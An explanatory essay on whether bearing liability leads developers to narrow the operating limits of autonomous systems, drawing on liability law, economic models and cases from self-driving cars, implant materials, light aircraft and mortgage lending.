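# Does bearing liability lead developers to narrow what autonomous systems may do?

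## Liability, operating limits and how to tell whether one causes the other

Autonomous systems are machines and programs that act without a person approving each step. They include cars that drive themselves on motorways, software that checks photographs of the eye for disease, programs that assess mortgage applications, and AI agents that buy things or send messages for their users. Any of them can injure someone or lose someone's money. Liability is the legal or contractual duty to pay for such harm.

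The firm behind a system also helps decide what the system may do. Operating limits, in any sector, specify the conditions in which a system may act, who may use it and what actions it may take. For example, a firm can restrict a car to motorways, or a program that analyses eye images to one model of camera.

Liability narrows a system's operating limits if the firm that must pay for the system's harms sets them tighter than it would have without the liability. Many tight limits have other causes. A car may drive itself only below 60 km/h because its maker fears lawsuits, or because its sensors lack the range for higher speeds. Shifting the liability to someone else would raise the limit only in the first case.

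Instead of narrowing what a system may do, a firm can also respond to liability by spending more on safety, raising the price, buying insurance or dropping the product altogether. Proof that liability costs a developer money is therefore weak evidence that the developer has narrowed what its systems may do.

### How a developer comes to bear a loss

Product liability requires the least proof from the injured person. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, software counts as a product. A claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless. This is called strict liability. One exception is that a maker is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The directive also covers only death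 and injury, damage to property not used purely for professional purposes, and loss of data that the owner did not use professionally. An AI agent that sends its user's money to the wrong account seems to cause none of these.

Operating limits affect whether a product counts as defective. Courts must consider the instructions for use and any use that the maker could reasonably foresee. A carmaker that prints "motorways only" in the manual but lets the system run in town may therefore gain little protection. A limit that the software enforces protects the maker better than one on paper, which is a reason to expect liability to affect what a system can physically do.

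Under a negligence rule, a developer must pay only if it fell short of a standard of care. It owes nothing if it can show it took reasonable precautions, and sensible operating limits are one such precaution.

A legislature can also assign liability directly. The *Michigan Vehicle Code* lets a carmaker run a fleet of automated cars for the public as a "SAVE project." The carmaker must insure each vehicle and, subject to the state's insurance code, assume liability for every incident in which the automated system is at fault. The same section, in force since December 2016, lets the carmaker set the fleet's geographical boundaries, and nothing in the section stops it from narrowing them in response to the liability.

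Finally, a firm can take on the loss by promise or contract. Hope (2022), in *Mercedes to be Responsible for Crashes Involving Drive Pilot System*, reported that Mercedes would accept blame if a fault in Drive Pilot, its system for driving on motorways while the driver looks away, caused an accident, and called this the first such commitment by a carmaker. The company was more guarded in its own legal overview, last updated in May 2024, which describes a mix of driver, keeper and manufacturer liability that depends on the individual case, with the manufacturer liable for product defects in automated and conventional cars alike. If that overview is complete, the promise shifted less of the loss to Mercedes than the headlines implied. Using the promise to test whether liability leads developers to narrow what their systems may do would first require establishing how much liability it added.

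### How a developer passes a loss on

The simplest way is to charge for it. Geistfeld (1997), in *Products Liability*, a survey of the economics, starts from a product that costs *p* to make and *s* to make safer, with a probability *r(s)* of causing an injury worth *L*. Its full price to the buyer is

*P = p + s + r(s)L*

If buyers bear the losses from injuries, they pay for the product and its safety measures up front and expect to lose some money to injuries later. If the seller bears those losses, it adds the expected amount to the price. The buyer's expected total is the same, so a seller who wants to offer the best deal spends the same amount on safety either way, up to the point where another dollar would save only a dollar of expected losses. Giving up a risky use is one way of spending on safety. On this reasoning, making the seller liable does not lead it to narrow what the product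 may do.

The result depends on buyers knowing the risk exactly and being the victims themselves. Geistfeld finds it more plausible that buyers underestimate the small risks of ordinary products. If they do, they demand too little safety, and liability changes what firms do. The second condition fails when an automated car hits a pedestrian, who had no part in the sale.

Insurance spreads the loss but can also weaken the incentive that liability gives developers to reduce risk. If an insurer charges the same premium however risky the product is, the developer saves nothing on premiums by making it safer. Geistfeld cites a US Commerce Department study which found that insurers in the 1970s rarely matched premiums to the risk of a manufacturer's products. He adds that later changes in the market restored much of the incentive.

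A disclaimer is a contract term under which the user gives up a claim. The EU directive bars such terms against the injured person, so a developer selling to European consumers cannot use one to avoid product liability. It can still recover losses from other firms, for example through an indemnity, which is a promise by one party to cover another's losses, usually on stated conditions. A software supplier may give an indemnity to the manufacturer that builds in its code, or receive one. Two developers under the same statute can therefore have quite different liability shares, meaning the fraction of an accident's losses that each finally bears. A developer's liability share, rather than the wording of the statute, could lead it to change an operating limit.

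### What operating limits look like

A car's limits are its operational design domain, which the manufacturer sets. The domain consists of the roads, speeds, weather and times of day in which the automated driving system is designed to work. Carmakers and lawmakers take their vocabulary from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineers' association SAE International, which contains the standard definition. The document gives the example of a feature that drives only in slow traffic and fair weather on well-kept, access-controlled freeways.

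A medical device's indications for use are the patients, equipment and purposes for which a regulator has authorised it. LumineticsCore, a program that detects diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina caused by diabetes), is for adults aged 22 or older who have diabetes and have not already been diagnosed with retinopathy. According to Digital Diagnostics' *Indications for Use*, it works with one camera, the Topcon NW400, and is not for certain patients, including those who are pregnant or report blurred vision.

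In lending, the limit may be a single number. Fannie Mae, a company that buys home loans from American lenders, runs Desktop Underwriter, a program lenders use to assess applications. *Desktop Underwriter Version 10.1* explains that the program estimates statistically whether the borrower will repay and separately assesses whether the loan is eligible. The program caps the borrower's debt-to-income ratio at 50%. Fannie Mae's *B3-6-02, Debt-to-Income Ratios* (2025) defines this ratio as total monthly debt obligations divided by total monthly income. Hollier (2026), in *Fannie’s DU More Restrictive Than Freddie*, reports that researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis describe the cap as an extra-regulatory limit on credit, one that goes beyond what regulation requires.

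An AI agent's limits are its permission scope, meaning the accounts and tools it may use, the amounts it may spend and the actions it may take without asking. An agent that books travel might be free to search any site and spend up to $200, with no access to its user's bank account. To spend more than $200, it would have to pass an approval gate, where it must get a person's consent before acting.

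Driving needs one more distinction, because the division of work between car and driver also affects who pays. SAE International grades automation from 0 to 5, and three of the grades matter for liability:

- Level 2: the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and correct it.
- Level 3: the car does all the driving within its domain. The driver may look away but must take over when the car asks.
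- Level 4: the car needs no driver within its domain. If something fails, it brings itself to a safe stop.

A higher level does not imply wider limits. Driverless airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades, on enclosed tracks.

Under German law as Mercedes-Benz describes it, the driver is responsible for the driving up to Level 2. At Level 3 the driver may look away from the road, but only while the system is operating within the domain the manufacturer has specified. By setting the limits of that domain, the carmaker therefore also determines when the driver may look away, and with that much of the driver's defence after a crash.

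### Three other reasons for a tight limit

A regulator, rather than the developer, may have set an operating limit. The United Nations rule for Level 3 lane-keeping systems, Regulation 157, originally allowed them to run at no more than 60 km/h. *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems* (Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter, 2025) describes the later extension to 130 km/h. The extension took effect on 4 January 2023, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, a record of the rule's amendments. Mercedes launched Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022 at up to 60 km/h, which was the legal maximum, so that limit doesn't show how the company weighed lawsuits.

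A developer may set operating limits because the system can't operate beyond them. SAE International treats this as the normal case, writing that the limits "generally reflect the technological capability" of the system. It adds in a footnote that a manufacturer may also set them for business reasons, such as revenue potential and risk management.

Revenue is the remaining alternative to liability as an explanation for narrow operating limits, since customers may not pay more for wider ones. In December 2024 Mercedes won German approval to raise Drive Pilot's top speed to 95 km/h. Mercedes-Benz's *Approved* (2024) gives an unchanged starting price of €5,950 and a free update for cars already built, so the extra 35 km/h earned the company nothing more per car. The increase may have helped it sell more cars, but a firm in that position has no strong reason to hurry towards the next increase,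 even if it will never face a claim.

Of these, capability is the hardest to separate from liability. A system usually makes gradually more mistakes as conditions get harder, and somebody at the firm decides how many are too many. That decision is bound to depend partly on who pays for the mistakes. When an engineer reports that a system "is not ready" for 130 km/h, the report may already reflect a judgement about damages.

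### Three comparisons

The easiest comparison is between the legal maximum speed and the limit the firm chose. At the end of 2024, German law allowed Level 3 driving at 130 km/h and Mercedes offered 95. The legal maximum cannot explain that gap, although the regulator still had to approve the system at the speed Mercedes proposed. The gap does not show which of the remaining explanations is right. Mercedes said it wanted to reach 130 by the end of the decade, which sounds like an engineering schedule. It had also made its liability promise by 2022 and later raised the limit from 60 km/h to 95, so the promise did not prevent an increase. The promise could still have kept the limit lower each year than it would otherwise have been.

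This comparison needs a numerical legal maximum. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, which require a system to match or exceed a competent human driver (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). That standard doesn't include a maximum speed from which to subtract the firm's own.

A second approach compares products from a single firm, which is liable for some of them while the user is liable for others. BMW Group's *Road to autonomous driving* describes one model that offers Level 2 up to 130 km/h and Level 3 up to 60 km/h. The engineers, brand, roads and buyers are the same for both, but the task changes along with the liability. A human watches for errors in Level 2 but not in Level 3, so the maker would have reason to keep Level 3 slower even if it bore no liability. A better test would hold supervision fixed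 and change only who pays. For instance, a software company might sell the same AI agent with an indemnity to large businesses and without one to other customers. If the indemnified version had narrower permissions, capability could not be the reason, though the two groups of customers might still want different things.

The strongest design follows firms through a change in liability and compares them with firms the change did not affect. Suppose one city makes the operators of delivery robots pay for pavement accidents and a neighbouring city does not. Before the change, operators in both cities open 80% of streets to their robots. A year later the figure is 60% in the first city and 75% in the second. Subtracting the second city's 5-point fall from the first city's 20-point fall gives an estimated liability effect of 15 points. This method, called difference-in-differences, can account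 for all three rival explanations at once, provided that the share of open streets would have changed equally in both cities without the new rule. Researchers cannot test that condition directly, so they usually check whether the two cities followed the same trend beforehand. American mortgages allow a similar comparison, because lenders became easier to sue over loans on one side of a legal threshold.

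The estimated effect of liability can be too small or too large. Firms that expect a law may adjust before it takes effect, which makes the change on that date look too small. If they tighten a single worldwide version of their software, the control group changes too, and the estimate is again too small. If a regulator toughens its safety rules in the same month, the estimate is too large because it includes the effect of both changes. The new European directive has the first two problems, because lawmakers adopted it in October 2024 for products reaching the market more than two years later, and many developers sell the same software inside and outside the EU.

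## Economic theory and the experience of earlier industries, 1980 to 2022

### How carefully, and how much

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell 1980) analyzes how liability affects how carefully and how much people drive. Under a negligence rule, a driver who takes due care does not have to pay damages if she hits a pedestrian. She therefore considers only what a trip is worth to her when deciding whether to make it, and she drives too much, because every extra mile adds slightly to the risk for pedestrians. Under strict liability she pays for every accident she causes, however careful she was, so she drives carefully and also gives up trips that are worth less to her than the damages she can expect to pay.

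Businesses respond in the same way, but through prices. Under a negligence rule, taxi drivers who take due care owe no damages, so competition holds fares to the cost of running a taxi, and people take more rides than they would if fares included the harm to pedestrians. Under strict liability, fares rise by that expected harm and demand falls. Customers who underestimate the risks to themselves, as Geistfeld thinks buyers of ordinary products do, also buy too much under a negligence rule. Under strict liability, the price of a restaurant meal (Shavell's example) includes the expected cost of food poisoning, so diners' beliefs about the risk don't affect how many meals they buy, except for harms such as death that money cannot fully compensate.

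Operating limits are partly a matter of care and partly a matter of how much a system is used. After a crash in heavy rain, a court can ask whether a careful maker would have let its cars drive themselves in such weather. If not, the maker was negligent, and both negligence and strict liability give it a reason to exclude heavy rain. But suppose the maker has taken every precaution a court would expect and its cars still crash more often in rain. Under negligence it doesn't pay for those crashes, so it lets the cars keep driving themselves in rain. Under strict liability it pays for them and may exclude rain. Strict liability should therefore produce narrower limits than negligence in conditions that stay dangerous after every reasonable precaution.

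Shavell also proved that no rule based on care and harm can lead both sides to choose the right level of activity. Drivers and pedestrians would each have to bear the whole loss to travel the right distance. Similarly, a firm that compensates its users in full leaves them little reason to use its system less when conditions are risky, so the firm has to limit risky use itself, through its prices or operating limits.

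### When a condition is worth allowing

Suppose a carmaker earns a margin *m* on every 1,000 km that its cars drive themselves in some condition, after all costs except accidents. An accident happens in those 1,000 km with probability *q* and causes a loss *L*, of which the carmaker bears the liability share *β*. It expects to pay *βqL*, so allowing the condition adds *m − βqL* to its profit. It allows the condition if

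*m > βqL*

The table illustrates this with invented numbers. The margin is $30 per 1,000 km in every condition, and each accident causes a $100,000 loss.

| Condition | Accident probability per 1,000 km | Expected payment, share 0 | Expected payment, share 0.5 | Expected payment, share 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, dry | 0.0001 | $0: open | $5: open | $10: open |
| Motorway, heavy rain | 0.0004 | $0: open | $20: open | $40: closed |
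| Town, night | 0.001 | $0: open | $50: closed | $100: closed |

With no liability, the carmaker allows the system to drive in all three conditions. If it bears half of each loss, it closes the town at night, and if it bears the whole loss, it closes rain as well. It closes a condition once its share of the loss passes *m/(qL)*, which is 0.3 for the town at night and 0.75 for rain. The threshold for the dry motorway is 3, and since no share can exceed 1, liability never closes it. The threshold depends as much on the margin as on the loss, so a fairly safe use can close if it earns very little, as happened with the plastics used in medical implants in the early 1990s.

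The rule takes the margin as given, but a firm that can charge by condition can raise it. At full liability the carmaker in the table loses $10 on every 1,000 km driven in rain. With a surcharge of more than $10 per 1,000 km, it could keep allowing use in rain and let customers decide whether the trip was worth the price. *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shavell 2019) describes a similar arrangement, in which makers of fully automated cars add a fee per mile equal to the damages they expect to pay. Mercedes, by contrast, advertised one starting price for Drive Pilot. A firm with a flat price must either charge everyone more or stop allowing use in the unprofitable condition, so flat prices should make narrowing more likely.

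In Shavell's 2019 model, strict liability for carmakers would leave safety and mileage about where they would be with no liability. Suppose two automated cars collide and each passenger loses $25,000. Each carmaker compensates the passenger in the other car and recovers the money from its own customers through the fee. A customer therefore pays $25,000 per accident, the same amount he or she would have lost without liability, although the accident has cost the two passengers $50,000 in total. Shavell's remedy is for carmakers to pay the damages to the state, so that passengers also bear their own losses. But he assumes that every car is automated and that every accident involves two of them, so that all the victims are also customers. Pedestrians pay no fee, and his taxi argument still holds for accidents that injure them.

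### Spending on safety can reopen a condition

So far the probability of an accident has been fixed. Let the carmaker buy a better radar that costs *s* = $8 per 1,000 km driven in rain and halves the accident probability there, from *q* = 0.0004 to *q′* = 0.0002. The radar is worth buying if

*β(q − q′)L > s*

At full liability, the radar costs $8 per 1,000 km and saves the carmaker $20 in damages in rain. Driving in rain then costs $28, including the radar, which is less than the $30 it earns, so the carmaker allows it again. At half liability, the radar saves $10, so the carmaker buys it even though it already allowed driving in rain. With no liability, the radar saves the carmaker nothing, and the cars go without it. In the town at night, the radar halves accidents, but driving still costs $58 at full liability and $33 at half, so the carmaker doesn't allow it in either case.

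The timing of a comparison therefore matters. A month after liability rises, limits would look tighter. Once the radar had reached the market, limits on operating in rain would look the same as before, and a researcher might conclude that liability had no effect, when it had halved the accidents. Narrowing should last only where engineers have no affordable way to prevent accidents.

Under negligence, by contrast, if courts regard the radar as due care, a carmaker that fits it owes nothing for the accidents that remain. For $8 it can let the system drive in town at night too, even though accidents there will cost other people $50 per 1,000 km. A court could prevent this only by finding that the carmaker was careless to allow driving in town at night at all.

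### Firms too poor to pay

The rule also assumes that the firm can pay what it owes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) studies parties that cannot. Someone with assets of $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as one of $30,000, since that is all they can lose. For the same reason, an electric utility with assets of $100 million may decide to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage.

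If the firm's assets are *y*, it opens a condition when *m > q × min(βL, y)*. A firm with only $20,000 and full liability expects to pay 0.001 × $20,000, or $20 per 1,000 km, in the town at night. That is below the $30 margin, so it opens all three conditions. A rich rival under the same law opens one, or two with the radar. The poorer firm also has no reason to buy the radar, which costs $8 and would save it only $4. Some of the mortgage companies that lent in the years before 2008 were in a similar position, with too little capital to honour their promises to buy back bad loans.

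In Shavell's model, a strictly liable firm with very few assets takes no care, and care rises with wealth. A negligence rule works better for firms with moderate assets. Under that rule they begin to take full care at a lower level of wealth, because due care removes their liability entirely, whereas under strict liability it only makes a payment less likely.

Poor firms have little reason to buy liability insurance. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on somebody else. Richer firms do buy cover, and its effect on safety depends on what the insurer can observe. Shavell expects insurers to base premiums on safety devices that they can check easily. It is much harder to check how well a utility trains its plant operators, so an insured utility has less reason to train them well. A software-enforced operating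 limit is closer to a safety device, since an insurer can inspect the setting. Insurers could therefore give developers a separate reason to set narrow limits.

Governments can also require firms to hold a minimum level of assets or liability insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that such requirements may improve decisions about whether to take up a dangerous activity and how safely to run it, but may also undesirably exclude some firms with low assets. Michigan, for example, requires a carmaker to insure each vehicle in a SAVE project.

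### A model of when driverless cars reach the market

Dawid and Muehlheusser (2020), in *Smart Products*, a preprint that a journal published in revised form in 2022, modelled how liability affects a product that becomes safer over time. A single firm is developing an automated car. At each moment it decides how much to invest in safety and, once the car is on sale, what to charge. Investment builds up a stock of safety knowledge, *S*, which lowers the car's accident rate *α(S)* and decays if the firm stops investing. Each accident causes a loss *D*. The firm pays *βD*, and the rest falls on the customer. Customers can buy a conventional car instead, and they differ in how much they value automation. The share of them who buy the automated car is

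*q = [A − (r + ρ)(p − c) − α(S) × k((1 − β)D)] / V*

up to a maximum of 1. (Here *q* means sales, no longer an accident probability.) *V* is the gap between the highest and lowest values that customers place on the car. *A* combines the extra value that the keenest customer sees in automation with the accident costs that a customer avoids by giving up a conventional car. The price is *p*, and *c* is the cost of building either car, which is also the price of a conventional one. Multiplying the price difference by *r + ρ*, the interest rate plus the yearly chance that a car reaches the end of its life, turns it into a cost per year.

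The last term in the brackets is the yearly accident cost that customers expect to bear. The function *k* makes this cost less than their full share, because some customers are uninsured and others have insurance that pays everything above a deductible. With the values that Dawid and Muehlheusser chose, customers responsible for a whole loss of $39,200 behave as if the loss were about $22,000.

The effect of liability depends on *k*, the fraction of their share of a loss that customers actually bear. The firm's most profitable level of sales falls as the firm and customer together bear more of each loss. The amount they bear is *βD + k(1 − β)D*. If customers bore their share in full, this amount would be *D* whatever the value of *β*, and the price would offset any shift of liability, as in Geistfeld's argument. Because they do not, moving liability to the firm raises the amount from about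 $22,000 of the $39,200 at a share of 0 to about $29,000 at 0.29 and the full $39,200 at 1.

Dawid and Muehlheusser fitted the model to the American car market of 2017. They used an average price of $34,782, an average car life of 15.6 years, and 7.4 insurance claims a year per 100 insured cars. They calculated the loss per accident by adjusting the social cost of American crashes in 2010, $836 billion, for inflation and dividing it by 24 million damaged vehicles. They assumed that 16% of customers value an automated car above a conventional one, based on research into how many people adopt new products early. They had no data on the cost of making a car safer, so they picked values that gave plausible launch dates and a liability share at which the firm would give up.

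A larger liability share reduces the firm's investment at first and increases it later. Before launch and soon after, the firm sells few or no cars, so liability mostly reduces the profit it can expect, and it invests less. Once it sells many cars, a larger share means that each improvement in safety saves it more in damages, so it invests more and its cars end up safer. For the first eight years the firm with no liability has the largest stock of safety knowledge, and the firm with a liability share of 0.29 takes 20 years to overtake the others.

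Liability also raises the price and delays the launch, to a little over seven years at a share of 0.29, but the first cars are safer. A firm with no liability starts selling when its cars have 12 accidents a year per 100 vehicles, well above the conventional rate of 7.4.

In the model, the firm never starts development if its liability share exceeds 0.29. This threshold depends on the invented development cost, so it is not an estimate of the real one. If development is cheap enough, the firm goes ahead even at full liability, and if it is expensive enough, the firm stays out even at zero liability. The model shows that between these extremes there is a range of costs at which the firm develops the product under a moderate liability share but not under a large one.

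A negligence rule speeds up early work on safety. The firm owes the whole loss while its car falls short of a safety standard and nothing once the car meets it, so it invests heavily to meet the standard. If the standard is in a middle range, the firm starts selling only once its car meets it. It still launches later than it would with no liability, but safety improves sooner than under strict liability. The standard with the greatest overall benefit is about 8.5 accidents per 100 cars, slightly worse than conventional cars. Standards in this range do not improve safety in the long run, because a firm that has met one is in the same position as a firm with no liability.

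In Dawid and Muehlheusser's model, a firm chooses how much to invest, when to launch and what price to charge. Its car has the same accident rate on all roads and in all weather, so the model covers timing and sales but not operating limits. The model could be extended by treating each driving condition as a separate product. Liability would then delay the car's launch in each condition and permanently rule out conditions in which it is too expensive to make safe. This is an extrapolation, and it ignores that what a firm learns on dry motorways helps it in the rain.

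A firm with a liability share of zero still bears some of the costs of an accident. Dawid and Muehlheusser cite Dieter Zetsche, then chief executive of Daimler, the owner of Mercedes, as arguing that the public would not tolerate automated cars even if they caused only a tenth of the deaths that conventional cars do. Lost reputation acts like an extra liability share that no statute can shift to someone else, so firms would keep their systems out of some conditions under any liability rule.

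### Surveys and studies of innovation

Evidence from manufacturers supports both halves of the theory. Dawid and Muehlheusser cite a 1988 survey of firms by E. Patrick McGuire for the Conference Board, a business research organisation. About a third of respondents said the threat of liability had led them to make products safer, and an equal number said it had led them not to introduce new products. The second figure may be too high, because firms that pay damages have an interest in reporting that damages do harm.

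Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore, in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s. Firms that spent more on liability insurance also did more research and development relative to their size, and the relationship turned negative only where liability costs were very high. A comparison between firms at one time can't show that one caused the other. A company that constantly brings out new products, for example, will do a lot of research and may also pay high premiums.

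*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) describes an earlier study by the same researchers that has a better design, because it follows American states as they changed their laws. Medical device patenting fell in states after they reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice claims, apparently because doctors with less to fear from lawsuits had less use for devices that prevent injuries. Device makers seem to respond similarly when they are sued themselves. Galasso and Luo's *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* found fewer new products in the categories that attracted lawsuits but no slowdown in patenting.

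None of these studies measures operating limits. A firm might spend more on research because it has barred its system from operating in certain conditions and wants to lift that restriction. Still, the results make the radar example more plausible, since they suggest that firms often respond to moderate liability by trying to reduce the harm.

### Cessna stops making small aircraft

American factories delivered almost 18,000 light and business aircraft in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. Cessna, the best-known maker of small planes, stopped producing piston-engined models in 1986, blaming the cost of product liability, but kept making jets and turboprops. In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which, as Galasso and Luo note, exempts makers of small aircraft from liability for planes more than 18 years old. Cessna then built a new factory in Kansas and was delivering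 piston aircraft again by 1997.

The order of events fits a liability explanation, and the company had stated its condition for returning before Congress acted. But much of the collapse in sales came in the early 1980s, when interest rates were very high and buyers could choose from a large stock of used aircraft. By the time the law changed in 1994, the economy had also recovered.

The Act also did less for new aircraft than its reputation suggests, because it removed only the claims that would arise after a plane's first 18 years. Cessna was liable for the planes it had already sold whether or not it built more, so by the rule *m > βqL* claims on those planes should not have affected its decision to resume production. The Act would have mattered more if Cessna was spreading the cost of those claims over the few new planes it sold.

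Cessna left a line of products entirely, and it had little opportunity to restrict how its aircraft were used instead. The pilot of a light aircraft decides where and in what weather to fly, and in the 1980s a manufacturer could not prevent a flight at night or in cloud. It could only print a warning or stop selling the aircraft. The maker of an automated car can also program the car not to drive in certain conditions, an option Cessna lacked.

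### Suppliers withdraw materials for implants

The chemical company DuPont found a middle course. Its customers included Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw joint implants, and each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material. The implants began to break up inside patients. In January 1990 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, told Vitek to warn surgeons to stop using them, and in June Vitek filed for bankruptcy.

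Vitek was now judgment-proof, so patients turned to its supplier. According to Galasso and Luo, 1,605 implant recipients and their spouses brought 651 lawsuits against DuPont. The company won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40 million, while its total revenue from jaw implants was a few thousand dollars. Legal doctrine already protected suppliers of raw materials that were not themselves defective. In the notation used above, DuPont's liability share turned out to be close to zero, but its expected loss was still large because *L* must include the cost of defending cases the firm wins.

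In January 1993 DuPont wrote to its customers that the "unpredictable and excessive costs of doing business" with implant makers no longer justified unrestricted sales. The letter set different terms for different uses of the same materials:

- For permanent implants, DuPont would phase out sales by the end of January 1994.
- For temporary implants, it would sell only under a contract that acknowledged the use and contained terms for managing the risk.
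- For medical products that stay outside the body, the old policy continued.

DuPont's decision was narrowing in the strict sense, because the company kept selling the polymers but restricted what customers could do with them. The case also passes most of the tests for ruling out other explanations. The FDA had not forbidden the sales, and the polymers had not changed, although the failed jaw implants may have taught DuPont something about how the polymers behave in the body. Low revenue did contribute. By one estimate, polymer suppliers' revenue from implants was only 0.005% of their revenue from other markets, so even a modest expected loss was enough to end sales for that use.

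Dow Chemical and Dow Corning also stopped supplying makers of permanent implants in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers and gave fear of lawsuits as their main reason. Many of the rest demanded strong indemnities, with proof that the buyer had enough insurance and assets to honour them.

Raising prices did not solve the problem for suppliers of implant materials. Galasso and Luo model a supplier whose material costs nothing to produce and whose customers would pay at most 1 per unit. Without liability, the most profitable price is 1/2. With an expected liability loss of *l* per unit, it is (1 + *l*)/2, so customers pay half of the extra cost and some stop buying. Once *l* exceeds 1, no price that anyone would pay covers the loss, and the supplier withdraws. In practice, suppliers could rarely charge implant makers more than other customers,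 because implant makers could buy the same material through wholesalers or second-hand. This gave suppliers a stronger reason to withdraw, as with the carmaker that can't add a surcharge for rain.

Galasso and Luo measured the consequences for implant makers by comparing patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They excluded jaw and breast implants, the two products at the centre of the lawsuits. The two groups followed similar trends before 1990. Afterwards, each narrow category of implant technology had about 0.56 fewer patents a year, a 36% fall from the 1.54 it would otherwise have had. Applications to the FDA for new high-risk devices also fell.

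A loss of public confidence in implants could have had the same effect, but several findings suggest otherwise. Hospital data on 32 procedures showed no significant drop in operations that use implants. American firms' implant patenting also fell by more than that of foreign firms, which sold in the same market but had easier access to suppliers outside the United States. DuPont's own patenting in the affected polymers did not decline, as one would expect of a company that had given up a tiny part of its business. Giving up that business cost DuPont almost nothing, and most of the damage fell on firms and patients further down the supply chain.

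Congress responded in 1998 with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act. It exempts suppliers of raw materials and components from liability for an implant if they took no part in designing, testing or making it and their material was not defective. It also lets them ask a court to dismiss a case early, which limits the legal costs that had driven DuPont out. Suppliers invoked the Act five times in its first 18 years and won each time.

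Implant patenting by American firms recovered relative to other devices within four or five years of the Act. The estimated difference between the years before and after the Act is only marginally significant (p = 0.086). Implant makers also found substitute materials and offered suppliers better indemnities and insurance during those years, which may have contributed to the recovery.

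## Mortgage lenders that could be sued or made to buy back loans, 2008 to 2026

American mortgage lenders faced a choice like DuPont's, since a loan to a borrower with weak credit earned little and could lead to a large claim. But lenders left much better records, with a credit score, debt-to-income ratio and date for every loan, so researchers can see which borrowers lenders stopped serving and when.

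### Who decides on a loan, and who pays if it fails

A lender enters an applicant's income, debts and savings, and the price of the house, into a program such as Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter or the equivalent from Freddie Mac, the other large buyer of American home loans. If Desktop Underwriter returns "Approve/Eligible", it also lists conditions to settle before the loan closes. An employee then collects the payslips and bank statements and checks them against the figures entered. Under Fannie Mae's *Invalidation of Limited Waiver of Representations and Warranties* (2015), the lender had to review the whole file for anything the program had not taken into account, and could set the program's recommendation aside.

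People and software make lending decisions together. Liability changed the rules that both applied, rather than restricting a system that had been lending by itself. A lender that stops accepting credit scores below 660 turns away a borrower with a score of 640 whether a program or a person reviews the file.

The lender usually sells the loan. If Fannie Mae buys it and the borrower later loses her job and stops paying, Fannie Mae bears the loss. But the lender has given assurances about the loan, called representations and warranties. If one is false, Fannie Mae can issue a repurchase demand, which requires the lender to buy the loan back. The lender's liability share is therefore close to zero unless the loan file is defective, in which case it is close to one.

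According to Fannie Mae's *Limited Waiver and Enforcement Relief of Representations and Warranties* (2025), the lender doesn't have to vouch for the borrower's creditworthiness on loans rated "Approve/Eligible", as long as the data it entered were complete, accurate and properly documented. Fannie Mae bears the risk that its program misjudged the borrower, but the lender is still responsible if the program was given the wrong figures.

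### Assurances that did not stop bad lending

Before 2008, lenders made many bad loans despite the assurances they gave loan buyers. *Representations and Warranties*, by McCoy and Wachter, describes a typical sale contract with more than 50 such assurances, covering the borrower's details, the appraisal and the absence of fraud. The seller was strictly liable under the contract. If an assurance was false and the loan lost value as a result, the seller had to correct the problem or buy the loan back, even if it could not have known the assurance was false. Yet subprime and other non-traditional loans grew from 20% of lending in 2003 to 50% in 2006, and by December 2007 a fifth of subprime adjustable-rate loans were at least 90 days late or in foreclosure.

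Almost nobody enforced the assurances while house prices were rising. Borrowers in trouble could refinance or sell, so few loans failed, and loan buyers had little reason to search old files for errors. As of 2005, false assurances had cost lenders next to nothing for years. By the time the claims came, many of the employees who had made the loans were gone. Investors in securities assembled by Wall Street banks also typically needed holders of at least 25% of an issue to vote before its trustee would pursue a claim.

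Many sellers also risked little by promising to buy back bad loans, because they had too few assets to pay a court judgment. More than 100 non-bank lenders with very thin margins collapsed after their funding dried up in 2007. Investors still took these promises seriously. Rating agencies advertised that they reviewed the assurances in every deal, and McCoy and Wachter argue that this false comfort led investors to put too much money into bad loans.

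Loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac came with stronger and more uniform assurances and performed better, as one would expect if enforceable liability improves lending. But the two companies also bought safer kinds of loans, so the comparison is weak evidence for that effect.

### Repurchase demands and overlays

After the crash, loan buyers did search the loan files. McCoy and Wachter report that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac collected $76.1 billion from more than 3,000 companies between January 2009 and September 2015, and dropped another $61.9 billion of repurchase demands. Some demands lenders received between 2011 and 2014 concerned loans from as far back as 1985. The totals since 2009 are $98.3 billion collected and $89.5 billion dropped, according to a later count in Inside Mortgage Finance's *GSE Repurchase Activity*.

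Lenders responded with overlays, which are their own rules that are stricter than the loan buyer or insurer requires. *Quantifying the Tightness of Mortgage Credit and Assessing Policy Actions* (Goodman, 2017) gives the example of a lender that requires a credit score of 660 when Fannie Mae would accept 620. The gap was wider for loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, a government agency that serves many borrowers with small deposits or weak credit. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Reform Initiatives Hold Promise* (2014), the agency could insure loans to people with scores as low as 580, but most of its lenders required 640. About 13 million Americans had scores between 580 and 640.

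An overlay is narrowing that can be measured directly, like the gap between Germany's 130 km/h limit and Mercedes's 95. Its cause is less doubtful, because an overlay does not reflect what the lender's software can handle. Fannie Mae's program would approve borrowers with credit scores of 620, and Fannie Mae would bear the loss if they defaulted and the loan file was sound.

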